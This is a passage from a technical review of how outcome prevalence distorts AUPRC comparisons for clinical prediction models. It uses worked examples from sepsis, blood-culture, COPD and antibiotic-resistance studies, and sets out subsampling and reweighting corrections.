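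That correlation is weaker support than it looks. The eight points come from only four datasets, so they aren't independent. The paper's text relates the tilt to the prevalence gap, but a figure caption gives the prevalence ratio, and these measures rank the comparisons differently. The bar exam comparison by race, for example, has the second-largest gap but the sixth-largest ratio.

The experiment did not test the main case for this report, a rare event whose prevalence differs widely between groups. Its intensive care groups had event rates of 9% to 14% and differed by a factor of at most 1.5, whereas sepsis was ten times as common among the oldest Boston patients as among the youngest. The correlations also do not measure how much worse a model chosen by AUPRC would perform for the low-prevalence group.

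### Which metric should choose the model

McDermott and colleagues encourage researchers to report both metrics, but also advise on which to use when choosing between models. They recommend AUROC when nobody knows yet how hospitals will use the model, because there is then no reason to prioritize fixing one ranking error over another. They also recommend it when missed cases do serious harm, as in early cancer screening, and when scarce care must be shared fairly among groups. They reserve AUPRC for cases where false positives are much worse than missed events and fairness between groups isn't a concern, such as choosing molecules for expensive laboratory tests.

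The first recommendation follows from Theorem 2, but it applies only to models tested on the same patients. Both theorems concern a single dataset, so we can't use them to judge whether an AUPRC of 0.35 at one hospital is better than 0.60 at another, or whether AUROCs from the two hospitals are comparable.

The advice on missed cases and scarce care is less convincing. Errors at low scores matter most when missing a case is especially harmful, and, as McDermott and colleagues acknowledge, errors at high scores matter most when care is scarce. AUROC weights errors equally at all scores. A measure of how each group fares near the top of the ranking would suit scarce care better. *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025) develops one that compares groups only within the first K places, for situations where nobody ranked lower receives anything.

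The case for AUPRC is strongest when a hospital can act only on its highest-ranked patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on a rare heart condition, selects models by average precision because screening focuses on the top-ranked patients. It also reports AUROC. Other papers choose AUPRC because the outcome is rare. *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration* makes it the primary measure because few ward patients deteriorate. It also repeats the claim that rarity inflates AUROC, a claim that *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) rejects.

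Even when capacity is limited, AUPRC only roughly reflects which ranking errors matter. Suppose a team can visit 20 of 1,000 patients a day, 20 patients have the event, and five of them are in the top 20. If the second-ranked patient has the event and the first does not, swapping them raises average precision by 0.025, but the team visits both anyway. If the sixth patient with the event is at rank 21, moving that patient up one place means the team visits them, which raises precision among visited patients from 25% to 30% but average precision by only 0.0007.

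A team that knows how many patients it can review can measure precision among that many top-ranked patients. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (2026) calculates the share of each day's five top-ranked patients who are truly ready to switch antibiotics. AUPRC makes more sense when capacity is limited but varies or isn't known yet.

Later papers have mostly cited the theorems rather than retested them. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), about detecting early cancer in the esophagus, cites them for the view that neither metric is always preferable, and adds that neither shows the workload from false alarms. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, repeat the criticism of AUPRC but don't accept AUROC as the solution, since it describes how a model would perform if it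 were ideally calibrated and so can overstate how reliable the actual predictions are. They propose a score that includes calibration and the relative seriousness of different errors, averaged over the range of prevalences a hospital might face.

### Comparing performance between groups

Developers also use these metrics to check whether a finished model serves all groups equally well. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025), a study of chest X-ray models, measures unfairness as the difference in AUPRC between groups, but a difference in prevalence alone can produce such a gap. If the F = R³ model from earlier had the same ROC curve in two groups, its AUPRC would be 0.309 in a group with 5% prevalence and 0.148 in one with 1%. To close that gap, a developer would have to make the model rank patients better in one group than in the other.

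The same problem affects automated searches for groups that a model serves badly, and *SubROC* (2025) predicts that AUROC will identify such groups more consistently. Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025), in *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, recommend using fairness measures that prevalence doesn't affect, such as equal recall, or adjusting the chosen measure for prevalence. One adjusted measure is the area under the precision-recall-gain curve, which rescales precision and recall. The software toolbox *meval* (2025) includes this measure but warns that it is often undefined for small samples with rare events.

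Equal AUROCs within groups don't guarantee equal treatment, because hospitals usually apply one threshold to everyone. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested PREVENT, an equation that predicts cardiovascular disease, on 166,088 people, of whom 1.8% had an event. The AUROC was 0.781 among Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.777 among the rest. When they instead counted every pair with at least one member from a given group, including pairs that cross groups, the value was 0.710 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.785 for the rest.

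A gap of this kind isn't proof of unfairness. If one group really has a lower risk, an accurate model will often rank patients in that group who have the event below patients in a higher-risk group who don't, as in the earlier example of wards and intensive care. The gap also depends on how researchers code the outcome. When Wang and colleagues used the time until the event instead of a yes-or-no outcome, the gap reversed, with 0.841 for Hispanic or Latino patients and 0.775 for other patients.

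## Differences observed across hospitals, patient groups and published studies

Hospitals usually differ in both prevalence and case mix, and few papers publish each patient's score, so readers have to estimate how much of an AUPRC difference comes from prevalence. They can use the precision formula to set limits on that amount if a paper reports only AUPRC and prevalence, and can estimate it much more closely if the paper also reports recall and false positive rates at several thresholds.

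### One blood-culture model in four hospitals

Doctors in emergency departments order blood cultures to look for bacteria in the blood, but most come back negative. Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department*, trained a model at VU Medical Center in Amsterdam to predict which cultures would be positive, so that doctors could skip the test for patients at low risk. The researchers tested the model on other patients from the same hospital and, without retraining, at three more hospitals.

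| Hospital | Positive cultures | AUROC | AUPRC (95% interval) | AUPRC expected from bell curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VU Medical Center, Amsterdam | 11.5% | 0.81 | 0.34 (0.29 to 0.38) | 0.41 |
| Academic Medical Center, Amsterdam | 11.2% | 0.80 | 0.38 (0.34 to 0.42) | 0.38 |
| Zaans Medical Center, Netherlands | 12.3% | 0.76 | 0.33 (0.31 to 0.36) | 0.34 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess, Boston | 5.4% | 0.75 | 0.19 (0.18 to 0.20) | 0.17 |

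The last column shows what the AUPRC would be at the same AUROC and prevalence if the scores followed two bell curves with equal spread.

The last two hospitals are the most useful pair because their AUROCs differ by only 0.01, while the prevalence of positive cultures was 12.3% at Zaans and 5.4% in Boston. AUPRC was 0.33 at Zaans and 0.19 in Boston. If the model had the same ROC curve at both hospitals and never ranked worse than chance, an AUPRC of 0.33 at Zaans would fall to between 0.17 and 0.28 at Boston's prevalence. The drop is largest if precision is the same at every recall, and smallest if precision is perfect up to some recall and at the chance level beyond it. Prevalence alone would thus lower AUPRC by 0.05 to 0.16, compared with the observed difference of 0.14. Bell-shaped score distributions with an AUROC of 0.76 give a drop from 0.34 to 0.18, so prevalence could plausibly explain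 the whole difference.

The patients in Boston were also younger than those at Zaans (median age 61 versus 71), with lower temperatures (36.8°C versus 37.4°C), slower heart rates and lower levels of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. Temperature and C-reactive protein were among the model's three most important predictors. Doctors in Boston seem to have ordered cultures for patients who looked less ill, which would explain why fewer cultures were positive. Unlike in the earlier simulations, the doctors' ordering habits probably affected both prevalence and the scores.

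AUROC was not higher in Boston, as it should have been if the extra patients without an infection had looked healthier and nothing else had changed. Perhaps the infected patients there also looked less ill, or perhaps a model trained in Amsterdam worked less well on American records, and the effects cancelled out. An analyst can't tell which explanation is right using only AUROC, AUPRC and prevalence, but patient-level scores could help. The analyst could give the positive cultures in Boston more weight until they made up 12.3% of the total, recalculate AUPRC, and compare the result with 0.33. Any remaining gap would come from differences in the score distributions or from chance. Comparing the two hospitals' scores separately for positive and negative cultures would show which group had changed. Some multi-site studies have adjusted their results to a common prevalence.

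AUPRC differed between the two Amsterdam hospitals even though their prevalence and AUROC were almost the same. The Academic Medical Center had the higher AUPRC despite slightly lower prevalence and AUROC. This difference may be due to chance, because the intervals overlap and the VU test set contained only about 185 positive cultures. The VU AUPRC was also 0.07 below the bell-curve estimate, so such estimates can be wrong by that much. The gap suggests that the model's highest scores were less selective at VU than its AUROC implies.

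Dividing AUPRC by prevalence would overcorrect here too. The model's AUPRC at the four hospitals is 3.0, 3.4, 2.7 and 3.5 times the chance baseline, so the model would appear to work best in Boston, where its AUROC was lowest.

Schinkel and colleagues report AUPRC because they consider it "more robust to class imbalances". They also expect that doctors who have the model may use it for a broader group of patients, which would change the share of positive cultures and therefore the AUPRC.

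AUPRC isn't a close match for this model's purpose either, because it mainly reflects the top of the ranking, while the hospital wants to identify patients at the bottom. In a prospective test on 590 patients, skipping cultures for everyone with a predicted risk below 5% would have avoided 179 tests and missed 5 of 76 pathogens. Reordering those 179 patients among themselves would barely affect AUPRC.

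### Patient groups with more antibiotic resistance

Prevalence can differ just as much between groups of patients in the same hospitals. In *Performance of Risk Models for Antimicrobial Resistance in Adult Patients With Sepsis*, Vazquez Guillamet, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 85,238 episodes of sepsis at ten hospitals around St Louis. Their deep-learning model predicted whether the patient had bacteria resistant to the antibiotic ceftriaxone and, if so, whether cefepime, a broader antibiotic, would still work. Across patient groups defined by age, severity of illness and medical history, AUPRC correlated with the prevalence of resistance (R = 0.79) but not with the number of episodes.

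Both findings are expected mathematically, because AUPRC depends on prevalence, while the size of a group mainly affects how uncertain the estimate is. A correlation of 0.79 means that a straight-line relationship with prevalence accounts for about 62% of the variation in AUPRC between groups. The rest would include sampling error, real differences in how well the model ranks patients within each group, and the curve in the actual relationship between AUPRC and prevalence. The groups also overlap, since one patient can be over 65, in septic shock and have a history of pneumonia, so the reported p-value of less than 0.001 probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

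A group can have a high AUPRC because the outcome is common in it, even if the model ranks its patients relatively poorly. Among episodes that began outside hospital or within two days of admission, AUPRC was highest, at 0.36, for patients who had already had resistant bacteria. The published counts imply that 18.6% of these patients' episodes involved resistance, compared with 1.1% for patients with no history of sepsis, pneumonia or related infections. If the model's scores follow bell curves for episodes with and without resistance, an AUPRC of 0.36 at 18.6% prevalence corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.70. Across all patient groups, the model's AUROC for episodes with this timing was 0.84 for resistance to ceftriaxone alone and 0.81 for resistance to both drugs.

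The model therefore probably ranked patients less well in the group with the highest AUPRC. This would make sense, because its strongest predictors, earlier infections and antibiotic treatment, are less useful for telling patients apart in a group where everyone has had a resistant infection.

The two kinds of resistance also differ in prevalence. Resistance to ceftriaxone alone occurred in 3.9% of these episodes and had an AUPRC of 0.27, while resistance to both drugs occurred in 1.8% and had an AUPRC of 0.13. If AUROC stayed at 0.84 and scores were normally distributed, the AUPRCs would be 0.26 and 0.15. On these assumptions, prevalence explains most of the gap, and the lower AUROC for resistance to both drugs explains much of the rest.

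Vazquez Guillamet and colleagues conclude that the variation in performance is a reason not to use one general model everywhere. The correlation with prevalence is not good evidence for this, because a model that ranked patients equally well in every group would show the same correlation.

In their data, resistant bacteria caused 3.6% of these episodes among patients with blood cancers at one hospital and 10.3% at another. A model that gave such patients the same predicted risk at both hospitals would be badly calibrated in at least one, however well it ranked patients within each. Local resistance rates therefore matter when deciding on treatment, regardless of their effect on AUPRC.

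### Two outcomes in the same patients

Ventura and colleagues used the same patients and method to predict two outcomes of different frequency. Among 17,018 people admitted with COVID-19 to 41 Brazilian hospitals, 9.5% needed dialysis and 18.0% died. The paper includes precision-recall curves but no AUPRC values. It gives precision and recall at five cut-offs for the predicted risk, so readers can estimate the effect of prevalence without assuming normal distributions.

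| Outcome | AUROC | Cut-off | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis | 0.93 | 50% | 37% | 3.4% | 54% |
| Dialysis | 0.93 | 10% | 84% | 13.2% | 40% |
| Death | 0.945 | 50% | 72% | 6.0% | 73% |
| Death | 0.945 | 10% | 92% | 13.1% | 61% |

At the 10% cut-off, the two models had almost the same false positive rate, but precision was 21 percentage points lower for dialysis. If dialysis had been as common as death, and the dialysis model's recall and false positive rate had stayed the same, its precision would have been 58% instead of 40%. Prevalence therefore accounts for about 18 of the 21 points, and the dialysis model's lower recall accounts for the rest. Ventura and colleagues rightly caution that the two outcomes differ in more than frequency.

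They emphasize the 50% cut-off more, where the dialysis model, despite its high AUROC, missed nearly two-thirds of the patients who needed dialysis. This is largely because a 50% cut-off is too high for a rare event. At 10%, the model identified 84% of these patients.

They also describe the dialysis model's precision-recall curve as close to random because it approaches the diagonal. But random ranking would give a precision of about 9.5% at every recall, and the model's precision was four to six times that.

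The dialysis model's highest scores are less selective than its AUROC suggests, which would lower its AUPRC at any prevalence. If its scores followed bell curves with that AUROC, it could catch 37% of dialysis patients while flagging only 0.8% of the others. It actually flagged 3.4% of the others, about four times as many.

Ventura and colleagues based their criticism of AUROC partly on experiments in which they balanced the training data by adding or removing patients. In the model that predicted death, for example, one balancing method reduced the gap between recall and specificity from 0.23 to 0.04, while AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.941.

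Balancing the training data tends to raise every patient's predicted risk, so more patients exceed a fixed cut-off. Lowering the cut-off has a similar effect and needs no retraining. With the original model and a cut-off of 20%, recall (88%) and specificity (90%) differed by only about 2 percentage points. AUROC hardly changed because the ranking of patients hardly changed, although it fell to 0.809 with a method that badly damaged the model.

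### Two COPD models with different horizons

Models from different papers are harder to compare because the patients, the outcome and the unit of prediction may all differ. For example, two models for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease, had almost equal AUROCs but very different AUPRCs. Zeng, Arjomandi and colleagues (2022), in *Developing a Machine Learning Model to Predict Severe Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease*, predicted which patients at the University of Washington's hospitals and clinics would have a flare-up in the next year severe enough for an emergency visit or hospital stay. Their AUPRC was 0.24, which they point out is three times the 0.08 that Ställberg, Lisspers and colleagues (2021) reported in *Predicting Hospitalization Due to COPD Exacerbations in Swedish Primary Care Patients*.

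The Swedish model predicted hospital stays over the next 10 days. Ställberg and colleagues divided each patient's history into 10-day windows and made one prediction per window, so events were much rarer than they would be over a full year. The main text of their article doesn't give the event rate, but we can calculate it from a conference presentation of the same model. In *Predicting hospitalization of Swedish patients due to COPD exacerbation with machine learning*, Lisspers, Ställberg and colleagues (2020) describe the AUPRC of 0.08 as 12.5 times as effective as a random classifier. A random classifier's expected AUPRC equals the prevalence, so about 0.64% of windows contained an event. By contrast, 28% of the patients had at least one recorded flare-up.

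Zeng and colleagues give an American event rate of 5.1% in their table comparing models, but this is the rate across all their data. In the test set, which determines the AUPRC, the rate was 2.42% (182 events among 7,529 patients).

| | Zeng and colleagues | Ställberg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1 year | 10 days |
| Prevalence in the test data | 2.42% | about 0.64% |
| AUROC | 0.866 | 0.86 |
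| AUPRC | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| AUPRC divided by prevalence | 9.9 | 12.5 |
| AUPRC expected from bell curves | 0.24 | 0.09 |

If risk scores are normally distributed in patients with and without the event, these AUROCs and event rates give AUPRCs close to both published values. Two equally good models could therefore easily have produced the threefold difference in AUPRC. Dividing each AUPRC by prevalence again overcorrects, and would even put the Swedish model ahead.

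The thresholds that Zeng and colleagues published allow a check that doesn't depend on bell curves. When their model flagged the 1% of patients at highest risk, it caught 32 of the 182 events (18%) and raised 43 false alerts, for a precision of 43%. The Swedish model had a precision of 11% at a similar recall of 16%. At the Swedish event rate, the American model's precision would have been about 16%, reducing its advantage from nearly fourfold to about 1.5-fold. Because the model raised only 75 alerts, the 95% interval for this adjusted precision is wide, from about 11% to 23%.

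Repeating this calculation at all 13 published thresholds, and using the reported AUPRC to fill in the curve above the strictest threshold, gives an AUPRC of roughly 0.10 to 0.12 at the Swedish event rate. On this estimate, prevalence explains about 0.12 to 0.14 of the 0.16 gap. The rest might mean that the American model is somewhat better, but the patients and tasks also differed. The estimate of 0.24 is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.18 to 0.31.

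The ratio of three is arithmetically correct but poor evidence that one model is better. The longer horizon of Zeng and colleagues' model is a stronger argument for it, since 10 days may be too short for preventive care to work.

Zeng and colleagues note that prevalence has a large effect on precision and use this to explain why some earlier models had higher precision than theirs. Annavarapu and colleagues' model, for example, had a precision of 48.1% on data with an event rate of 11.63%. It caught 17% of events with a false positive rate of 2.5%. Zeng and colleagues' model caught 31% at a similar false positive rate of 2.3%, and would have had a precision of 64% at the older study's event rate. Adjusting for prevalence helps their model in this comparison but removes most of its lead over the Swedish model. The AUPRC comparison in their next paragraph needed the same adjustment.

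The COVID-19 pandemic allowed a cleaner comparison within the same hospitals. Patients with COPD made far fewer emergency visits and had fewer hospital stays in 2020, so the event rate fell from 5.21% for predictions made from 2018 data to 2.42% for those made from 2019 data. Zeng and colleagues trained a model for each year, using the same algorithm and settings, and flagged the 10% of patients at highest risk.

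| Data used for prediction | Event rate in the following year | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 5.21% | 0.847 | 46% | 24.2% |
| 2019 | 2.42% | 0.866 | 57% | 13.7% |

Precision fell by almost half even though recall and AUROC were both higher. At the earlier event rate, the 2019 model's recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of 26%, so the lower event rate explains the entire fall. No model that flagged 752 patients could have exceeded 24% precision in the second year, because there were only 182 events.

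This is still not a pure prevalence shift. Patients who went to hospital during the pandemic may have been sicker than the usual patients, which could have made them easier to identify. The higher AUROC is consistent with that, but its interval overlaps the earlier year's.

### Test sets with added cases

Prevalence in a test set can also be high because of how researchers selected the patients. According to Vazquez Guillamet and colleagues, earlier models of antibiotic resistance used only patients with positive cultures, and resistance rates in the published development data were 20% to 40%. Among all patients with sepsis in their own study, including those with negative cultures, the rate was about 8%. AUPRC would be higher in the culture-positive group for a model that ranks patients equally well, but it would apply only to patients already known to have a positive culture, and doctors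 have to choose the first antibiotic before they know the culture result.

Outcome prevalence can vary widely even between test sets for a single model. *Longitudinal image-based prediction of surgical intervention in infants with hydronephrosis*, a study of infants with swollen kidneys, used validation sets from three hospitals with surgery rates of 5%, 12% and 67%. The chance baseline of AUPRC therefore ranges from about 0.05 to 0.67.

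Listing the chance baseline next to each result makes such differences visible. *External validation of predictive models for diagnosis, management and severity*, a study of appendicitis in children, includes the expected scores of a coin flip in its table. In the original German data, a logistic regression model had an AUPRC of 0.88 for diagnosing appendicitis and 0.53 for predicting its severity, compared with 0.43 and 0.12 for a coin flip. These baselines make the gap between 0.88 and 0.53 look smaller, although the AUROC was also lower for severity (0.82 against 0.91).

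Some researchers deliberately balance their test data. Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*, found that most earlier studies of sepsis prediction had used data in which added cases raised the prevalence to as much as 50%. They cite a survey of 409 American hospitals in which sepsis affected 1.8% to 12% of patients, with a mean of 6%. Their model, SERA, combines doctors' notes with laboratory results and vital signs and makes a prediction each time a doctor writes a note. They reported results on both real data and data balanced with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial cases by blending real ones.

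| Predictions 12 hours ahead | Prevalence per note | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 50% | 0.94 | 87% | 13% | 87% |
| Real data | 0.8% | 0.94 | 88% | 18% | 4% |

The AUROC is the same in both rows, but precision drops from 87% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for every true one. Goh and colleagues don't give AUPRC values in the main text, but normally distributed scores with an AUROC of 0.94 would give an AUPRC of about 0.94 on the balanced data and 0.32 on the real data. The false positive rate also differs, so the artificial cases or the retraining changed more than prevalence.

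If only the training data are balanced, AUPRC still reflects the original event rate. Ställberg and colleagues removed non-events from their training data but tested on data with the original event rate, so their AUPRC of 0.08 applies to the population they studied. An AUPRC from a balanced test set would apply to a hospital where half of all predictions precede an event.

On the real data, the prediction horizon affected SERA much as it affected the Epic model. For predictions 48 hours ahead, 1.2% of notes were positive, AUROC was 0.87 and precision was 4%. For predictions 4 hours ahead, AUROC was 0.92, but only 0.1% of notes were positive and precision was 1%.

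Goh and colleagues then projected SERA's precision for hospitals with different sepsis prevalences. For predictions 12 hours ahead, they estimated a precision of 8.3% at a prevalence of 1.8%, 24% at 6%, and 40% at 12%. These estimates match the precision formula, since a recall of 88% and a false positive rate of 18% give R/F = 4.9, and multiplying the prevalence odds by 4.9 gives the odds of precision in each case. Goh and colleagues conclude that the precision is suitable for clinical use.

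But the projection applies a per-note recall and false positive rate to per-patient prevalences of 1.8% to 12%. About 6% of patients had sepsis in the Singapore hospital where SERA was developed, so the projection implies a precision of about 24% there. The measured precision was 4%, because only 0.8% of notes were written in the 12 hours before sepsis.

A doctor who receives an alert after writing a note would therefore see a precision close to the 4%. Calculating precision per patient would require counting how many patients had at least one alert. The test set contained about 22 notes per patient, so a patient without sepsis had many chances to trigger a false alert. The false positive rate per patient was therefore almost certainly higher than 18%.

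## Putting results from different datasets at the same prevalence

An analyst can use subsampling or reweighting to calculate the AUPRC at a chosen reference prevalence (π0), given either the patients' scores or the recall and false positive rate at a range of thresholds. Both methods assume that the datasets differ only in how common the event is. Corrections that use only the AUPRC and the prevalence don't work.

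### Quick corrections to the finished score

The quick corrections compare AUPRC with its chance baseline, which is the prevalence. One subtracts the baseline, another divides by it, and a third rescales AUPRC so that chance is 0 and a perfect ranking is 1. For the F = R³ model from earlier, they give the following values.

| Prevalence | AUPRC | AUPRC − π | AUPRC / π | (AUPRC − π) / (1 − π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
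| 50% | 0.785 | 0.285 | 1.6 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 0.554 | 0.354 | 2.8 | 0.44 |
| 10% | 0.416 | 0.316 | 4.2 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.309 | 0.259 | 6.2 | 0.27 |
| 2% | 0.204 | 0.184 | 10.2 | 0.19 |
| 1% | 0.148 | 0.138 | 14.8 | 0.14 |

The model is the same in every row, so a correction that worked would give the same value throughout its column. Division makes the model look nine times better at 1% prevalence than at 50%, and rescaling makes it look four times worse. Subtraction gives values that rise and then fall as prevalence changes.

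Richardson and colleagues tried all three corrections on their simulated classifiers, and none of them removed the effect of prevalence. The exact values for those classifiers show that the worst can still score higher than the best when prevalence differs. After division, the worst classifier scores 1.8 at 1% prevalence and the best scores 1.7 on balanced data. After rescaling, the worst scores 0.25 on balanced data and the best scores 0.11 at 1% prevalence.

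No formula can reliably convert an AUPRC to a different prevalence using only the AUPRC and its original prevalence, because the area doesn't preserve the shape of the curve. At 10% prevalence, the F = R³ model and the yes-or-no rule have almost the same AUPRC (0.416 and 0.414), but at 1% they have 0.148 and 0.064. The formula would have to turn nearly identical inputs into very different outputs.

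One can convert an AUPRC to a new prevalence by recalculating precision at every threshold on the curve and taking the area again. Richardson and colleagues conclude that there is no trivial way to separate a classifier's performance from the imbalance in its dataset, which is true when the AUPRC is available without the curve.

### Subsampling

The most direct way to change a test set's prevalence is to leave some patients out. Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre proposed this in 2013 for software that detects facial movements. Siblini and colleagues describe the method as randomly discarding cases until the test set has the chosen prevalence, calculating the usual measures, and averaging them over several draws. Averaging helps because a single draw could, by chance, discard more of the difficult cases than the easy ones, or the reverse.

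For a clinical test set, the steps are:

1. Choose π0.
2. If prevalence is below π0, keep every patient with the event and a random sample of the others, with (1 − π0)/π0 non-events per event. If prevalence is above π0, keep every patient without the event and sample the events instead.
3. Calculate precision or AUPRC on the patients who remain.
4. Repeat with new random samples and average the results.

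The largest clinical example is *Predicting Sepsis in Multi-Site, Multi-National Intensive Care Cohorts Using Deep Learning* (Moor, Bennet and colleagues, 2021), which combined five databases from Switzerland, the Netherlands and the United States. Sepsis developed in 17.1% of the 156,309 intensive care stays. Before testing, the researchers brought each test set to 17% prevalence by randomly removing stays without sepsis where prevalence was too low and stays with sepsis where it was too high. They averaged the results over ten draws, which together included more than 98.3% of the sepsis cases.

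They counted results by stay, and a model could raise at most one alarm per stay. On the four databases with the fullest set of variables, their deep-learning model's precision at 80% recall averaged 39.3% when they tested it on new patients from the database it was trained on. Precision was 29.3% when they instead combined models trained on the other databases.

| Test | AUROC | Precision at 80% recall | False alarms per true alarm | Median warning before sepsis |
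|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same database | 0.847 | 39.3% | 1.5 | 3.7 hours |
| Models from other databases | 0.761 | 29.3% | 2.4 | 1.8 hours |

Both rows use the same test patients at the same prevalence, so prevalence can't explain the ten-point drop in precision. At 17% prevalence, these precisions correspond to false positive rates of about 25% and 40%. A hospital that imported the models would therefore have over 50% more false alarms, although Moor and colleagues call the loss of precision minor.

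The researchers excluded hospitals in eICU, a multi-hospital American database, where fewer than 15% of patients had recorded sepsis. They suspected that some sepsis cases at these hospitals were missing from the records. If so, the exclusion was sensible, because matching can't correct for missing diagnoses. Suppose 17% of patients have sepsis but only half of the cases are recorded, and a model has a recall of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. The unrecorded cases it detects count as false alarms, which raises the apparent false positive rate to 16.5%. Matching to a prevalence of 17% then gives a precision of 50%, when the true figure is 62%. But some of the excluded hospitals may really have had less sepsis, and we can learn little about such hospitals from the results.

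Subsampling also wastes data. Raising prevalence from 1% to 20% in a test set of 10,000 patients means keeping all 100 events but only 400 of the 9,900 non-events in each draw. Lowering prevalence is worse because it discards events. Subsampling a test set of 2,000 events and 8,000 non-events to 1% prevalence would leave only 81 events. Averaging many draws evens out the random variation between them, but AUPRC estimates tend to be too high when there are few events, and averaging doesn't correct this because it affects every draw.

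### Reweighting the false positives

Reweighting keeps every patient and changes how much each false positive counts. A dataset has 1/π − 1 non-events per event, and at the reference prevalence it would have 1/π0 − 1. Each non-event therefore has to stand for

s = (1/π0 − 1) / (1/π − 1)

non-events. The procedure is:

1. Calculate s.
2. At each threshold, multiply the number of false positives by s and leave the true positives alone.
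3. Calculate the prevalence-adjusted precision, TP / (TP + s × FP), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives.
4. For AUPRC, average this precision over the patients with the event.

Siblini and colleagues call the result of step 3 "calibrated precision", although it does not measure whether predicted risks are accurate. It equals the precision that Bayes' rule gives for the same recall and false positive rate at prevalence π0, so the dataset's own prevalence cancels out.

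Tuttle and colleagues tested version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 31,951 hospitalizations in Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis. Its recall was 62%, which gives about 650 true alerts, and its false positive rate was 12.4%, which gives about 3,832 false alerts among the other 30,902 hospitalizations. To compare this with the Michigan test of version 1, where sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalizations, we first calculate s. There are 29.46 non-events per event in Boston and 13.29 at 7% prevalence, so s is 13.29/29.46, or 0.451.

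| | Boston as measured (3.3%) | Boston adjusted to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 650 | 650 |
| False alerts | 3,832 | 1,728 |
| Precision | 14.5% | 27.3% |

Version 1 had a precision of 12% in Michigan. Before the adjustment, the two versions look similar on this measure. Afterwards, version 2 has more than twice the precision, and it also has nearly twice the recall. (Differences between the patients may explain part of this.)

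The same steps work for a whole ranking. In the earlier list of ten patients, those ranked first and fourth have the event, so average precision is 0.75 at 20% prevalence. At a reference prevalence of 5%, s is 19/4, or 4.75. Precision at the first event is still 1, because no false positives rank above it. Two false positives rank above the second event and now count as 9.5, so precision there is 2/11.5, or 0.17. The adjusted average precision is 0.59. Software that accepts case weights can calculate this if each event has a weight of 1 and each non-event a weight of s.

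Siblini and colleagues compared reweighting with subsampling on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. For several reference prevalences, the AUPRC from a single reweighted calculation was very close to the mean AUPRC from 1,000 subsampling runs.

They also tested whether the adjusted score changes with the difficulty of the task and not with prevalence. In one simulation, they drew a million cases from two heavily overlapping bell curves and lowered prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Ordinary AUPRC fell greatly, while AUPRC adjusted to 50% stayed almost constant. In another, they moved the bell curves closer together to make the task harder, and picked a new prevalence at random each time. The adjusted score fell smoothly, but the ordinary score rose and fell with prevalence, which would make it difficult for someone monitoring a model to notice the decline in performance.

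The method extends to any measure that comes from a single confusion matrix. Guesné, Hanser and colleagues (2024), in *Mind your prevalence!*, write all four cells in terms of recall, specificity, prevalence and the total number of cases. Replacing the prevalence with π0 then gives the measure at π0. Their examples, from software that predicts the properties of chemicals, use the Matthews correlation coefficient, which measures the correlation between predicted and actual classes. In one example, researchers stop making predictions for chemicals unlike those in the model's training data. Recall rises from 0.68 to 0.71 and specificity from 0.85 to 0.89, but the coefficient drops from 0.520 to 0.377 because prevalence among the remaining chemicals has risen from 60% to 90%. At a reference prevalence of 50%, the coefficient rises from 0.538 to 0.610, reflecting the gains in recall and specificity.

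Brabec and colleagues also prefer formulas to subsampling. Reweighting gives the same answer on average, uses all the data and involves no random draws, so subsampling makes sense mainly for measures that are hard to reweight.

### Models that raise repeated alarms

Evaluators of models that score patients every few minutes have to choose the unit of prediction before they match prevalence. Hyland, Faltys and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure*, used two units. Their system uses intensive care data from Bern to predict, every five minutes, whether a patient's circulation will fail in the next eight hours. With each five-minute time point as the unit, the full model had an AUPRC of 0.467.

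The researchers considered alarms and events more meaningful to clinicians than time points. When they counted alarms and events, the system went silent for 30 minutes after each alarm. Recall was the share of circulatory failures with an alarm in the preceding eight hours, and precision was the share of alarms followed by a failure within eight hours. The AUPRC was 0.63, compared with 0.467 for time points. The model and patients were the same, so the difference comes entirely from the way of counting. Adjusting for prevalence would not make results comparable if they were counted in different units.

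They then tested a smaller version of the system on 9,040 patients in the American database MIMIC-III. Failure followed within eight hours at 3.1% of time points in Bern but only 1.8% in MIMIC-III. To compare precision, they adjusted the American results to the Bern prevalence using the formula for s. This gives s = 0.573, so 100 false positives in MIMIC-III counted as about 57. An unadjusted precision of 30% would become 43%.

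When recall is calculated over events and precision over alarms, there is no single share of positive cases to put into the formula. Hyland and colleagues therefore ran random scores through the same alarm system, including its silencing of alarms. Random scores ordinarily have an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, so the researchers used the AUPRC of the resulting alarms as each dataset's event prevalence.

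This extension is reasonable, but it needs a stronger assumption than the version for single predictions. The two hospitals must have the same rate of true alarms in the hours before a failure and the same rate of false alarms in other hours. Failures in quick succession, or gaps in the recorded data, could change how silencing affects these rates even if the model ranks time points equally well in both hospitals.

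*RMS* (Hüser, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), a later system from an overlapping team, uses the same correction. It predicts whether an intensive care patient's lungs will fail to supply enough oxygen in the next 24 hours. The AUPRC of random alarms, which the team calls the "detectable event prevalence", depends on the prediction horizon. At 80% recall, precision was 45% in Bern and 38% in Amsterdam after adjusting the Amsterdam figure to the Bern prevalence.

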